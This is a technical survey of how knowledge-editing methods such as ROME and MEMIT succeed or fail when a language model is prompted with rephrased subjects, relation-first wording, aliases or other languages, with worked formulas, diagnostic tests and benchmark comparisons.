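The left-hand side of each condition is the numerator of the share, so dividing both conditions by k*ᵀC⁻¹k* expresses them as shares. In the worked example, ε₁ is 3, and setting ε₂ to 0 gives the threshold of 0.375. Making the new answer nine times as probable as the old one requires a lead of about 2.2 logits, which raises the threshold to 0.65.

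An alias that falls below the robustness limit must fail in this simplified model, but one above it can still fail if v* points in an unhelpful direction. An unrelated key within the specificity limit is safe, while one beyond it may change. Both limits depend on the length of v*, so making v* longer lets more distant aliases work but also lets more distant unrelated subjects change.

Yan and colleagues then measured whitened similarity at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 facts from CounterFact, scaled so that a subject's key scores 1 against itself. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten rephrased names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They also shuffled the tokens of each name into ten random orders, and placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before the original prompt.

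Rephrasing or shuffling the name generally lowered the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Long unrelated text lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

To see how this affected answers, they edited one fact at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new object became the model's top prediction. The table shows the success rate on 400 other facts from CounterFact, averaged over three runs.

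| Model and method | Edit prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject tokens | After long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 99.7 | 84.0 | 29.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.9 | 31.4 | 97.6 |

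The order is as expected from the similarities, and it is the same in all three models. On zsRE, ROME's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell further, from 92.1% on edit prompts to 44.4% on prompts with rephrased subjects. Because of these results, the researchers trained an adapter that moves the keys of other names towards the edited key.

ROME succeeded with 61% of rephrased subjects even though their similarities were mostly below 0.4, probably because a small share of the correction is often enough. ROME's search for v* keeps raising the new object's probability after it has overtaken the old one, so the full correction is usually larger than necessary. Yan and colleagues also found that the MLP's output vector at the edited key was much longer after the edit than before.

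An edit that doesn't trigger on shuffled tokens hasn't failed, because "Slovenia" with its tokens reversed no longer names the country. The score for shuffled tokens is useful because it shows how strongly the key depends on token order.

Some of the failures with rephrased subjects may also be unrelated to the edit. Yan and colleagues kept only facts that the unedited model could recall, but a model that can recall a fact about Slovenia may not associate the country with every alternative name that GPT-4o-mini generates for it.

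They also found problems with specificity. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated tokens whose keys closely matched those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was the word "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists, and the closest for "BMW Z3" came from a sentence about a Toyota Celica. The nearest keys can therefore belong to similar entities instead of other names for the same one. The scores for these pairs are not scaled by the subject's similarity to itself, so they don't measure what share of an edit to Michael Jordan would also apply to Kobe Bryant.

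### Testing the answer before and after the edit

The check on a failing prompt should start by running it on the unedited model. Suppose the prompt is "The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in the city of". If the unedited model doesn't answer "Seattle", it may not be able to identify the tower from this description, so failing to answer "Paris" after the edit is no evidence against the edit. If it does answer "Seattle", the difference between the logits for "Seattle" and "Paris" indicates how large a change the edit has to make for this wording.

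The next step is to run the same prompt through the edited model and calculate the lead again. The change in the lead is more informative than a pass or a fail. An edit that reduces the lead from 6 logits to 1 has affected the output, but not enough to change which answer is ahead, while one that leaves it at 6 has had no net effect.

If the check must give a pass or fail, the result depends on the scoring rule. The usual rules for zsRE and CounterFact, which *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also follows, score only the answer itself and miss any contradiction that comes later. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model write up to 50 tokens and requires the new object to appear and the old one to be absent. A model that begins with "Paris" and then returns to "Seattle" fails this test.

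Searching the output for words also produces errors. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked such matches by hand and found a tendency towards false positives. For instance, "The Space Needle is not in Paris" would count as a match because it contains the new object. The rule against the old object can also reject a good answer, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris, not Seattle". A sample of the outputs is therefore worth reading too.

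A passing result can also be fragile. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. When the old answer is nearly as probable as the new one, losing a small part of the correction may bring it back.

### Measuring the key

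One can measure the share by running the prompt, saving the key at the edited layer for every token, and calculating s(k) for each. The edit is expected to act at the last token of whatever refers to the subject, but checking every token shows whether it acts anywhere else. The calculation takes little compute because the vector b is the same for all prompts, so each token needs only one dot product.

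Someone who has the weights from before and after a ROME edit can compute the share without C. The product (W' − W)k points either along the correction or directly against it. The size of the share is the length of this product divided by the length of (W' − W)k*, and the product's direction gives the sign.

The edited key has to be the one the software used. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME's implementation mixed two versions of k* in the update, one averaged over random prefixes and one with no prefix. For some facts, the mismatch made the update so large that a single edit ruined the model. Using the averaged key throughout lowered the worst perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from about 26,000 to 71 in one model. With the mixed version, the averaged key may not receive a share of exactly 1, so 1 may be the wrong reference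 value for the measurement.

Whether a prompt triggers the edit also depends on the layer. He and colleagues compared keys from original and rephrased prompts for 500 facts in GPT-J. The average cosine between them fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, and success on rephrased questions fell with it. When the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, asking about that fact alone produced the new answer 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5 and 31.7% after an edit at layer 20. Averages of ordinary cosines can't show which individual prompts will fail, but these do show that a match at one layer is weak evidence of a match at another.

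Other methods need small changes to the formula:

- For a single AlphaEdit edit, the projection P takes the place of C⁻¹, so the share is k*ᵀPk / k*ᵀPk*.
- MEMIT needs a separate measurement at each edited layer. The keys should come from the edited model, because changes in lower layers alter the keys above them.
- When MEMIT writes many facts at once, the vector K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹k lists how much of each fact's correction the token receives. Dividing the entry for one fact by the same entry at its own edited key gives a score on the usual scale.

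A share of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing what share unrelated text receives. For ROME, the formula for b gives an estimate. The average squared share on ordinary text is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over that text equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If the edited key's value is close to that average, a typical share on unrelated text is about 1/√6400, or 0.0125. Hu and colleagues found occasional large values, so it is better to measure the share on a few thousand unrelated tokens and count how often it reaches 0.05.

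### Forcing the edited value in

A low share doesn't prove that the key caused the failure, because the prompt might have failed even with a perfect match. You can test this by running the failing prompt through the unedited model and replacing the MLP's output with v* at the token that refers to the subject, in the layer that the edit changed. Everything after that layer runs as usual. Meng and colleagues do the same with the edit prompt when they search for v*. For MEMIT, the equivalent is to replace the hidden state at the highest edited layer with the target state z.

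If the model now answers "Paris", the later layers can use the new value with this wording, and the edit failed because of the key. If it still answers "Seattle", a closer key would not have been enough.

For a description such as "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair", several tokens might carry the reference, so it makes sense to try forcing v* at each one. Success near the end of the prompt is weaker evidence, because v* might push the model towards "Paris" whatever the question. A good control is a prompt about a different relation for the same tower, such as its color. If forcing v* produces "Paris" there too, the test hasn't shown that the model treats v* as a location.

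We can use the same technique to measure the share of the correction a prompt needs, without the linear assumption. We add a fraction of the correction v* − Wk* to the original output, rather than setting the output to v*, and raise the fraction from 0 to 1. The fraction at which "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle" is the share this prompt needs. In the worked example, the alias had a share of 0.25 and needed 0.375, so a key that produced a modestly larger share would have been enough.

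Together, the share and the forced value identify the likely cause:

| Highest share at a token that refers to the subject | Answer with the value forced in | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as on unrelated text | New | The edited key is absent |
| Clearly higher, but below what the prompt needs | New | The key is too different |
| Close to 1 | Old | Later layers restore the old answer |
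| Low | Old | The key does not match, and later layers favor the old answer as well |

If the share is above what the prompt needs and the forced value works, but the edited model still fails, the measurement probably doesn't match the edit in the model. The software may have used a different k*, or later edits may have changed the same weights.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe what they call superficial editing. It is a likely example of later layers restoring the old answer, but they also found that the new answer was weaker at the last subject token, so the key may not have matched fully.

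### Models in which the trigger is visible

Some recent models let us check directly whether a prompt triggers an edit. They have a memory that looks up learned vectors by short sequences of tokens. DeepSeek introduced this design as Engram, and models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now use it. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in a model of this type, LongCat-Flash-Lite, by changing only the memory's vectors. A changed vector has an effect only if its exact sequence of two to four tokens appears in the text, so each update is either active or inactive at a given token.

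They tested the edits on 4,000 paraphrases that they had not used for editing. Only 1.95% of the paraphrases did not activate any update for their own fact, but these accounted for 50.36% of the failures.

To check that the updates caused the new answers, Cai and colleagues took 5,850 prompts on which the edit had worked and switched off the updates for each prompt's fact, an average of fewer than five per prompt. The edit then failed on 5,228 of these prompts. Switching off the same number of updates for other facts caused no failures. The remaining half of the failures on paraphrases occurred even though the prompt had activated at least one of the right updates.

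## Prompts that put the relation before the subject

An edit computed from "The Space Needle is located in the city of" should also work on "The city that is home to the Space Needle is". The second sentence is a relation-first prompt, in which the words for the relation come before the subject. Unlike a question whose answer is the Space Needle, it still contains the same name tokens, but the last of them, "le", now comes after the relation.

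Nobody seems to have measured how much this order affects edits. Studies suggest that unedited models get information about the subject from its own tokens in either order, which is encouraging for editing. Less is known about whether the key at "le" still matches the edited key.

### What changes at the name and after it

In "The Space Needle is located in", attention at "le" can draw only on "The Space Needle". In the relation-first prompt it can also draw on "The city that is home to", so the key at "le" may shift. Write the new key as k* + d, where d is the shift. The share of the correction that the token receives (its whitened similarity to k*) is then

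s(k* + d) = 1 + bᵀd, with b = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Only the part of the shift along b affects the share. In the earlier example with two numbers per key, the edit needed a share of 0.375, so it would fail only if the relation's words removed more than 60% of the match.

ROME has some protection against this because it averages k* over random texts in front of the name, and most of its edits survived long unrelated text in tests by Yan and colleagues. But unrelated text may be an easy case, because a model is more likely to combine the name with a relevant phrase such as "the city that is home to".

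The new value can also reach the end of the prompt by fewer routes. In the subject-first prompt, "in" can read the value directly from "le" or from "located", which can itself read it from "le". In the relation-first prompt, "is" is the only token after "le", so it has to read the value directly from "le", though it can do so at any later layer.

Sometimes the prompt ends with the subject, as in "Name the city that is home to the Space Needle". The edit then adds its correction to the hidden state at "le", the subject's last token, and the model predicts the next word from that same hidden state.

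When a prompt ends with the subject, a ROME edit may not work as well. ROME optimizes v* to work when attention carries its information to a later token, and the same vector may have a different effect at its own position. When Deng and colleagues wrote ROME edits at the last token of the question, success fell sharply. This is only weak evidence of a problem, since those edits also took their keys from a different token. Chat models mostly avoid the problem because their format adds markers after the user's message.

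### Where unedited models find the subject

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the last token of a prompt to chosen earlier tokens and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model and blocked attention in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

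Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later.

They then split the prompts by word order. Information about the subject reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. ROME writes at layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, so it should generally insert the new value early enough for either word order.

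Blocking the relation's tokens, however, did more damage when they came first, and the damage spread across all the layers. Geva and colleagues suspect a bias towards the first position, because blocking the first token of a prompt usually does a lot of harm whatever that token is, and in a relation-first prompt that token belongs to the relation.

Leaving the first token unblocked reduced the largest effect of blocking the subject from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation fell from about 20% to under 5%. These drops fit the paper's explanation, but the control pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between the two orders would remain.

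There may also be a simpler reason. The experiment compares the effects of blocking the tokens before the last one. In "The Space Needle is located in", the last token is part of the relation. In the relation-first prompt, the last token is "is", so nearly all the information about the relation has to come from earlier tokens.

A second recall study found a less tidy picture. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, added noise to either the subject or the relation, then restored single hidden states at the last token. Their main template put the subject first, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they found three stages:

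- In layers 0 to 3, restoring a state helped with neither the subject nor the relation.
- In layers 4 to 15, it helped only with the relation.
- From layer 16 onwards, it helped with both.

Wang and colleagues also tried two templates that put the relation first, "Tell me that the … of … is" and "If I want to know the … of …, the answer is". The relation still took effect before the subject, but the gap was smaller and the stages were harder to tell apart. They also suspect position bias but did not test it. If the gap shrinks because the subject's information arrives earlier, an edit in a high layer could come too late, and an edit in a low layer would be safer.

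*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) reported a wide gap on relation-first prompts. Agarwal copied the hidden state at the last token from one prompt to another, at every second layer. Copying from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" tests the relation, since the answer should become "French". Copying from "The capital of Japan is" into the same prompt tests the entity, the study's word for the subject, since the answer should become "Tokyo". The table gives the layer at which each kind of copying first worked in more than 40% of cases.

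| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The gap may look so much clearer here because the studies used different measures. Wang and colleagues could detect any rise in the answer's probability, while Agarwal counted only cases in which the output changed to the expected answer. A small early effect of the subject would show up only in Wang's measure.

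The studies also disagree about grammatical tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the subject took effect first in tasks such as forming the past tense. Agarwal included past tenses and plurals, and the relation still took effect first in the pooled results. All eight of Agarwal's templates put the relation before the subject, so the study can't show what changing the order does.

Another of Agarwal's experiments is more relevant to editing. It copied the state at the subject's own token rather than the last token's state, for example replacing the state for "France" with the one for "Japan". This changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, it worked better than copying the last token's state until around layer 20.

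Edits to that model often use layers 4 to 8, so the model should still have plenty of later layers in which to retrieve the new value, even when only "is" follows the name. The edit's key could still be a problem. Both prompts in each pair used the same relation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the relation had changed the state at the name.

### Evidence from edited models

Most tests on edited models provide little evidence about the effect of the words before the name. For example, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used edits based on sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and found that changing "is" to "is not", either in the edit or in the test, made little difference. We should expect this change not to affect the key in a ROME edit, because "not" comes after "Darrieux". The words before the name, "The mother language of", stayed the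 same.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared the keys of two facts about one subject when MEMIT edited both into GPT-J, and found a cosine close to 1. This means the relation's words barely moved the key, provided that some of the edit prompts put the relation first. If they all put the subject first, the keys would match almost automatically, and the result would not be evidence about word order. The ordinary cosine can also be high when the whitened similarity is much lower.

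Diffusion language models give a rough idea of what might happen when the relation enters the key. In these models, the relation's wording affects the key at the subject's name whether it comes before or after the name. After 1,000 edits to LLaDA-8B, Guo and colleagues found that the share of the correction that paraphrases received averaged 0.61 to 0.62 at the token with the strongest match. The share was 0.03 for prompts about other subjects.

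So rewording the relation can remove a good part of the match and still leave the key much closer to the edited subject than to other subjects. Whether a share of 0.6 is enough also depends on the value. When Guo and colleagues fitted their edits to versions of the sentence with parts hidden, the share on paraphrases stayed the same, but the new object's average lead over the old one more than doubled. An ordinary model may lose more or less of the match than LLaDA does.

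### How many test prompts already put the relation first

CounterFact contains prompts in both orders. Meng and colleagues drew each edit prompt at random from a list of templates for its relation, then drew two paraphrases from the remaining templates. They did not control for word order or report paraphrase scores separately for each order.

One record printed in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses the edit prompt "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is". Both of its paraphrases start with his name, as in "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes spoke the language". To pass on the paraphrases, the edit must also work when the subject comes before the relation.

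A sample of 18 records from the start of CounterFact gives an idea of the mix:

| Order of the edit prompt | Records | Subject-first paraphrases | Relation-first paraphrases | Relation on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation first | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Subject first | 12 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

A third of the edit prompts put the relation first. A third of the paraphrases reverse the order of their edit prompt, mostly from relation-first to subject-first. Only 3 of the 36 change from subject-first to relation-first, as in the Space Needle example.

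This mix limits how bad the effect could have been in the 2022 results. ROME failed on 3.6% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL. If the whole test set resembled the sample and all of those failures came from switches from relation-first to subject-first, about 86% of those switches would still have passed. If all the failures came from the opposite switch, only 57% of those switches would have passed, though that figure is based on three prompts.

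The guarantee no longer holds under stricter scoring. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and required the new object to be the top answer, 45.6% of paraphrases failed. Prompts that switch the order make up a smaller share of the sample than that, so the score is consistent with all of them failing.

A full count could easily replace the sample of edit prompts. According to *Dataset Card for "counterfact-tracing"*, that version of the data stores each of the 21,919 prompts as the text before the subject, the subject, and the text after it. If the first part is empty, the prompt puts the subject first. The paraphrases need more care because many begin with an irrelevant sentence, so the text before the name does not always express the relation.

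The questions in zsRE are harder to sort. In "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", "What year" comes before the name and "commissioned" comes after it. English questions usually begin with the question word, so the key at the name can often reflect the kind of answer needed. Rephrased questions usually begin this way too, which makes zsRE a poor test of what happens when the order of the relation and the subject changes.

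### A two-by-two test

No published study appears to split edit success by word order. To do so, one could take the same facts, edit each from a subject-first prompt and separately from a relation-first prompt, and test both edits on both orders. This gives four success rates:

| | Test prompt: subject first | Test prompt: relation first |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt: subject first | A | B |
| Edit prompt: relation first | C | D |

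The average cost of switching order is

(A + D − B − C) / 2

and the extra difficulty of relation-first test prompts, whatever the order of the edit, is

(A + C − B − D) / 2

If B and C are low while A and D are high, the edits work well only when the editing prompt and the test prompt use the same order. If B and D are both low, relation-first prompts are hard to change even with an edit made for that order. Measuring the share at the name and forcing in the value would then show whether the key or the later layers are responsible.

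Every test prompt should use different wording from the edit prompt. Otherwise A and D would benefit from repeating the edit prompt exactly, and a drop in the edit's success caused by new wording would look like an effect of switching the order. For an edit based on "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the subject-first test could be "The Space Needle stands in the city of". The unedited model should also complete every prompt with "Seattle", as in any check of an edit.

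It would help to record the difference between the two objects' logits as well as the edit's success. The dataset card for counterfact-tracing recommends this difference because it cancels out the effect of cues that only indicate what type of fact should come next. "The city that is home to" may cue a city name more strongly than "is located in" does, raising the logits of both "Seattle" and "Paris".

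A description of the test also needs to include how the software computes k*. The formula in the ROME paper uses random text followed by the name alone, so the relation's words never enter the edited key. Both edits of a fact then have the same k*, and any difference between the rows comes from v*, which ROME fits to the full edit prompt. If the software instead runs the whole edit prompt after each random text, a relation-first prompt puts the relation's words into k* as well. Running the test both ways would show whether including them helps relation-first prompts, and how much it worsens results on subject-first ones.

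## Other names, spellings and tokenizations of the subject

An edit can fail when the subject is given another name. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model edited to place Slovenia in Antarctica may still place the Republic of Slovenia in Europe. Moving the relation to the front of a sentence keeps the name's tokens, but using a different name replaces some or all of them, so the key at the last token may no longer match the edited key. A different spelling or a missing space can have the same effect.

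On one widely used set of aliases, ROME's reported scores in GPT-2 XL range from 53% to at least 86.8%. Part of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers filtered and scored the tests. Scores are lower for names in other languages, especially those in another script. We can use the mechanism to predict the effects of misspellings, capitals and inflected endings, but the alias benchmarks don't score these cases separately.

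### How a model joins the tokens of a name

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Slovenia" into "Sloven" and "ia". Many other names could end in "ia", so the key at that token can identify the country only after attention has brought in information from "Sloven". Researchers call this joining of tokens detokenization.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced how twelve models combine the tokens of a word in English text. In layer 1, a few attention heads pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the last token of the word. The MLP in that layer then combines the signal with the last token's own vector. In words of up to six tokens, the pieces still come together at the last token, and the tokens in between relay information. Most of this happens in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The depth depends on how a model encodes the positions of tokens, not on its size.

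*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested whether one could decode a whole word from the hidden state at its last token. This usually worked after three to five layers, but some words took up to 15, and it never worked for 23% of multi-token words. Multi-word names seem to go through a similar process. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers build a single representation for names such as "Beats Music".

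These results support writing an edit at the last subject token, but they also suggest that the edited layer may be too early in some models. In a model with 32 layers, the first 6% to 30% is roughly layers 2 to 10. ROME usually edits layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, so the model may still be joining the tokens when the edit takes effect. Two spellings with similar states at layer 12 could have quite different keys at layer 5. In GPT-2 XL, the same range ends at about layer 14, before the layer that ROME edits.

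### Why two names can have different keys

A model can answer correctly about a subject under two names without giving the names similar keys. It may have learned the fact separately for each name, much as it stores the two directions of a fact separately. Training rewards correct predictions but doesn't require the MLP to receive the same vector for both names.

How much of the edited key survives depends partly on which tokens the names share:

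| Name in the edit | Name in the prompt | What the names share |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Republic of Slovenia | The final tokens, with new words in front |
| Prince | Prince Roger Nelson | The whole edited name, at the start of the longer one |
| Prince Roger Nelson | Prince | Only the first word |
| World Health Organization | WHO | No words |

An edit to "Slovenia" may not carry over to "Republic of Slovenia", even though both names end in the token "ia". ROME averages its key over random text placed before the name, which should make the edit less sensitive to preceding words. But "Republic of" is part of the name, so attention at "ia" may draw on it more than on unrelated text. Yan and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B's keys for rephrased names of Slovenia, reduced to two dimensions, and found some close to the original name's key and others far from it.

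The musician Prince is a different case because his short name comes first in his full name, "Prince Roger Nelson". The key at "Prince" is the same in both names, since later tokens can't change it, so an edit written there also applies fully in the longer name. It may still fail if the model takes its answer from "Nelson", where the old information could be intact. The edit also applies at "Prince" in "Prince Edward Island", which is a risk with any short name that begins longer ones.

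The reverse direction is harder because an edit written at "Nelson" has no matching token in a prompt that contains only "Prince". The edit carries over only to the extent that the two tokens' keys are similar.

Abbreviations often share no tokens with the full name, and many are ambiguous. "ABA" can mean the American Bar Association or the American Basketball Association. In "The ABA, which represents lawyers, was founded in", the word "lawyers" comes after "ABA", so it can't affect the key there. An edit made under the full name may therefore miss this prompt. An edit made under the abbreviation may change facts about both organizations. The alias benchmarks mix abbreviations with other aliases, so their scores don't show how often either problem occurs.

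An informal experiment with ROME on GPT-2 suggests which keys match. The edit changed the source of cheese from cow's milk to cow dung. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, even when other text preceded the word. But it sometimes changed the answer for particular cheeses such as cheddar, feta and gouda.

The experimenter then edited the model's fact about each cheese in turn and measured the effect on the others. Editing "cheese" reduced the log-probability of "milk" after "cheese" by 8.13, making "milk" about 3,400 times less likely. The edit also made "milk" less likely for every other cheese tested, although usually not by enough to change which answer was ahead. Editing "cheddar" affected "cheese" more than it affected "cheddar" itself.

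The results varied with the wording of the prompts, so the sizes of these effects don't mean much. The pattern still fits Yan and colleagues' finding that the closest key to "Michael Jordan" belonged to Kobe Bryant. Words that appear in similar English sentences can have closer keys than words with the same meaning. GPT-2's training data may also have contained too little French for "fromage" to be a fair test.

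### Scores on alias benchmarks

The best-known alias test is part of RippleEdits, a benchmark of edits and the related facts that should change with them. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) took aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and inserted them into a fixed sentence for each relation. For example, after editing who Prince's siblings were, they tested the same sentence with "Prince Roger Nelson" in place of "Prince".

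ROME, MEMIT and MEND were tested on models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX, along with a baseline that states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. When the prompt used an alias for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Scores were much lower on most of the other tests, such as those that combine the new fact with a second fact.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, got much lower alias scores from the same benchmark. They used 120 edits from its Popular subset, which covers well-known subjects, and chose them for their two-step questions instead of their aliases. The table gives percentages for the edit itself and for aliases:

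| Method | GPT-2 XL, edit | GPT-2 XL, aliases | Llama-2-7B, edit | Llama-2-7B, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 53 | 99 | 73 |
| MEMIT | 55 | 22 | 98 | 79 |
| IKE | 96 | 1 | 93 | 5 |
| SAKE | 45 | 70 | 47 | 63 |
| MEGA | 80 | 64 | 82 | 64 |

IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. SAKE and MEGA, the newest methods here, don't change the model's weights. They shift its hidden states whenever a detector classifies a prompt as related to the edit. SAKE shifts them in the last layer, while MEGA, which Cao and colleagues introduced, shifts them across many middle and late layers.

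On GPT-2 XL, the two newer methods appear to handle aliases better than ROME, but the scores may not be comparable. Some variants of MEGA scored 100% on aliases although only 2% to 5% of their edits worked. The alias score probably covers only successful edits, so a variant with few successes could still get a perfect score.

If so, multiplying the two columns gives a rough share of all edits that worked under both names. On GPT-2 XL, this share is about 51% for both ROME and MEGA and 32% for SAKE. On Llama-2-7B, it is 72% for ROME, 77% for MEMIT and 52% for MEGA. By this measure, the newer methods have no advantage on aliases.

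A second benchmark, UniEdit, has 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, show alias results only in a chart, without exact figures. Their overall generality score mixes aliases with rewordings, reversed facts and questions of several steps:

| Model | No edit | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.0 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
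| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 55.1 |

The evaluation did not include MEMIT. ROME's score on Llama 3.1 is slightly below that of the unedited model, even though 75.8% of its edits worked on the edit prompt. The averages include reversed facts and multi-step questions, which are hard for these methods, so they are weak evidence about aliases. The scoring is also generous, because each token of the answer only has to be among the model's five most probable tokens, which helps explain why an unedited model can score above 50.

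UniEdit's edit prompts can contain the alias being tested. One begins "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics)", and its alias question asks about geotechnics. A method that trains on the whole sentence can learn the alias from it. ROME benefits less from the alias if it writes at the end of "Geotechnical engineering", because its key then comes from a token before the alias.

### Why the scores disagree

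In Yan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, ROME worked with only 61% of rephrased subjects, while the lowest rate Cohen and colleagues found was 86.8%. One likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of aliases. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, takes its aliases from Wikidata, which lists names that people actually use, and has an average of 1.3 to 4.7 alias queries per edit, depending on the subset. Yan and colleagues used ten rephrasings per subject, which for a person with one common name would almost have to include nicknames or descriptions.

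Wikidata aliases may also share more tokens with the original name, but neither paper reports scores by shared tokens. This would be easy to check by tokenizing both names in the same sentence, counting how many tokens match from the end, and comparing the success rates of aliases with and without a matching final token. Aliases that contain the whole edited name, like "Prince Roger Nelson", should form a separate group.

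The studies also used different filters. Cohen and colleagues kept a query only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit, so in their alias queries the model already knew the fact under the alias. Yan and colleagues checked only that the model knew the fact under the original name.

The filter can have a large effect on alias scores. In the Popular subset, 71% of queries of all kinds passed it for GPT-2 XL. If the same share of alias queries passed, and every excluded query would have failed after the edit, an alias score of 86.8% would fall to about 62% without the filter, and a perfect score would fall to 71%. For the original LLaMA model, 87% of queries passed, so under the same assumptions these two scores would fall to 76% and 87%.

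In Cao and colleagues' tests, ROME's alias scores were 53% on GPT-2 XL and 73% on Llama-2-7B, a little below these ranges. If Cao and colleagues didn't filter out queries that the models couldn't answer before the edit, that could explain much of the gap between the two papers. The estimate probably overstates the effect, since an edit can sometimes work on a query that the model previously got wrong.

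RippleEdits also has more lenient scoring, which favors higher results. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and accepted any known name for the new object anywhere in that text, while Yan and colleagues required the new object to be the model's top prediction. A model that writes a few neutral words before naming the new object therefore passes only the first test.

When the new fact was put in the prompt, Cohen and colleagues' method scored at least 86.8% on aliases, while IKE, which also uses the prompt, scored 1% and 5% in the later tests. Neither method depends on an edited key, so the aliases' keys can't explain the difference. This suggests that something else in the setup also matters, and it makes the other alias scores in the later paper harder to trust.

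I would expect a fair score for aliases of well-known subjects to fall somewhere between the two sets of results.

### Names in other languages

A name in another language is an alias, and the sentence around it is also in that language, so both the key and the way the model uses the value can change. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* provides the widest comparison.

 

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) made edits in English on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them in 11 other languages, using a multilingual version of zsRE. ROME scored 99.4 in English, 63.3 in German, 59.4 in French, 59.2 in Chinese, 53.1 in Vietnamese, 49.8 in Russian and 48.7 in Thai. MEMIT scored within about three points of ROME in each of these languages.

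A form of fine-tuning that scored only 63.8 in English still scored 44.4 in Thai, so part of each score probably has little to do with the edit. The lower scores therefore don't show that half of the edits carried over.

Shared tokens seem to explain some of the loss. Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts into Águila-7B, a model for English, Spanish and Catalan, and tested them across English and Catalan. They measured how far the tokens of a subject's two names overlap with the Jaccard index:

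J = (tokens in both names) / (tokens in either name)

J is the number of tokens two names share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, so two three-token names with two tokens in common have a J of 2/4, or 0.5. Edits carried over from one language to another much less well when the subject's names in the two languages had a J of 0.5 or below than when J was 1. Even when the tokens were identical, the new object's lead in probability shrank in the other language, although the new object usually stayed ahead.

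The two groups may also differ in other ways. People's names tend to stay the same in translation, while the names of institutions often change, and facts about institutions might be harder to edit. The index also ignores token order and gives no special weight to the last token, which matters most for the key.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured the keys directly in Llama 3.1 8B. For ROME, they used the whitened similarity, which gives the share of an English edit's correction that the name receives in another language. This share peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. Chinese was between German and these two.

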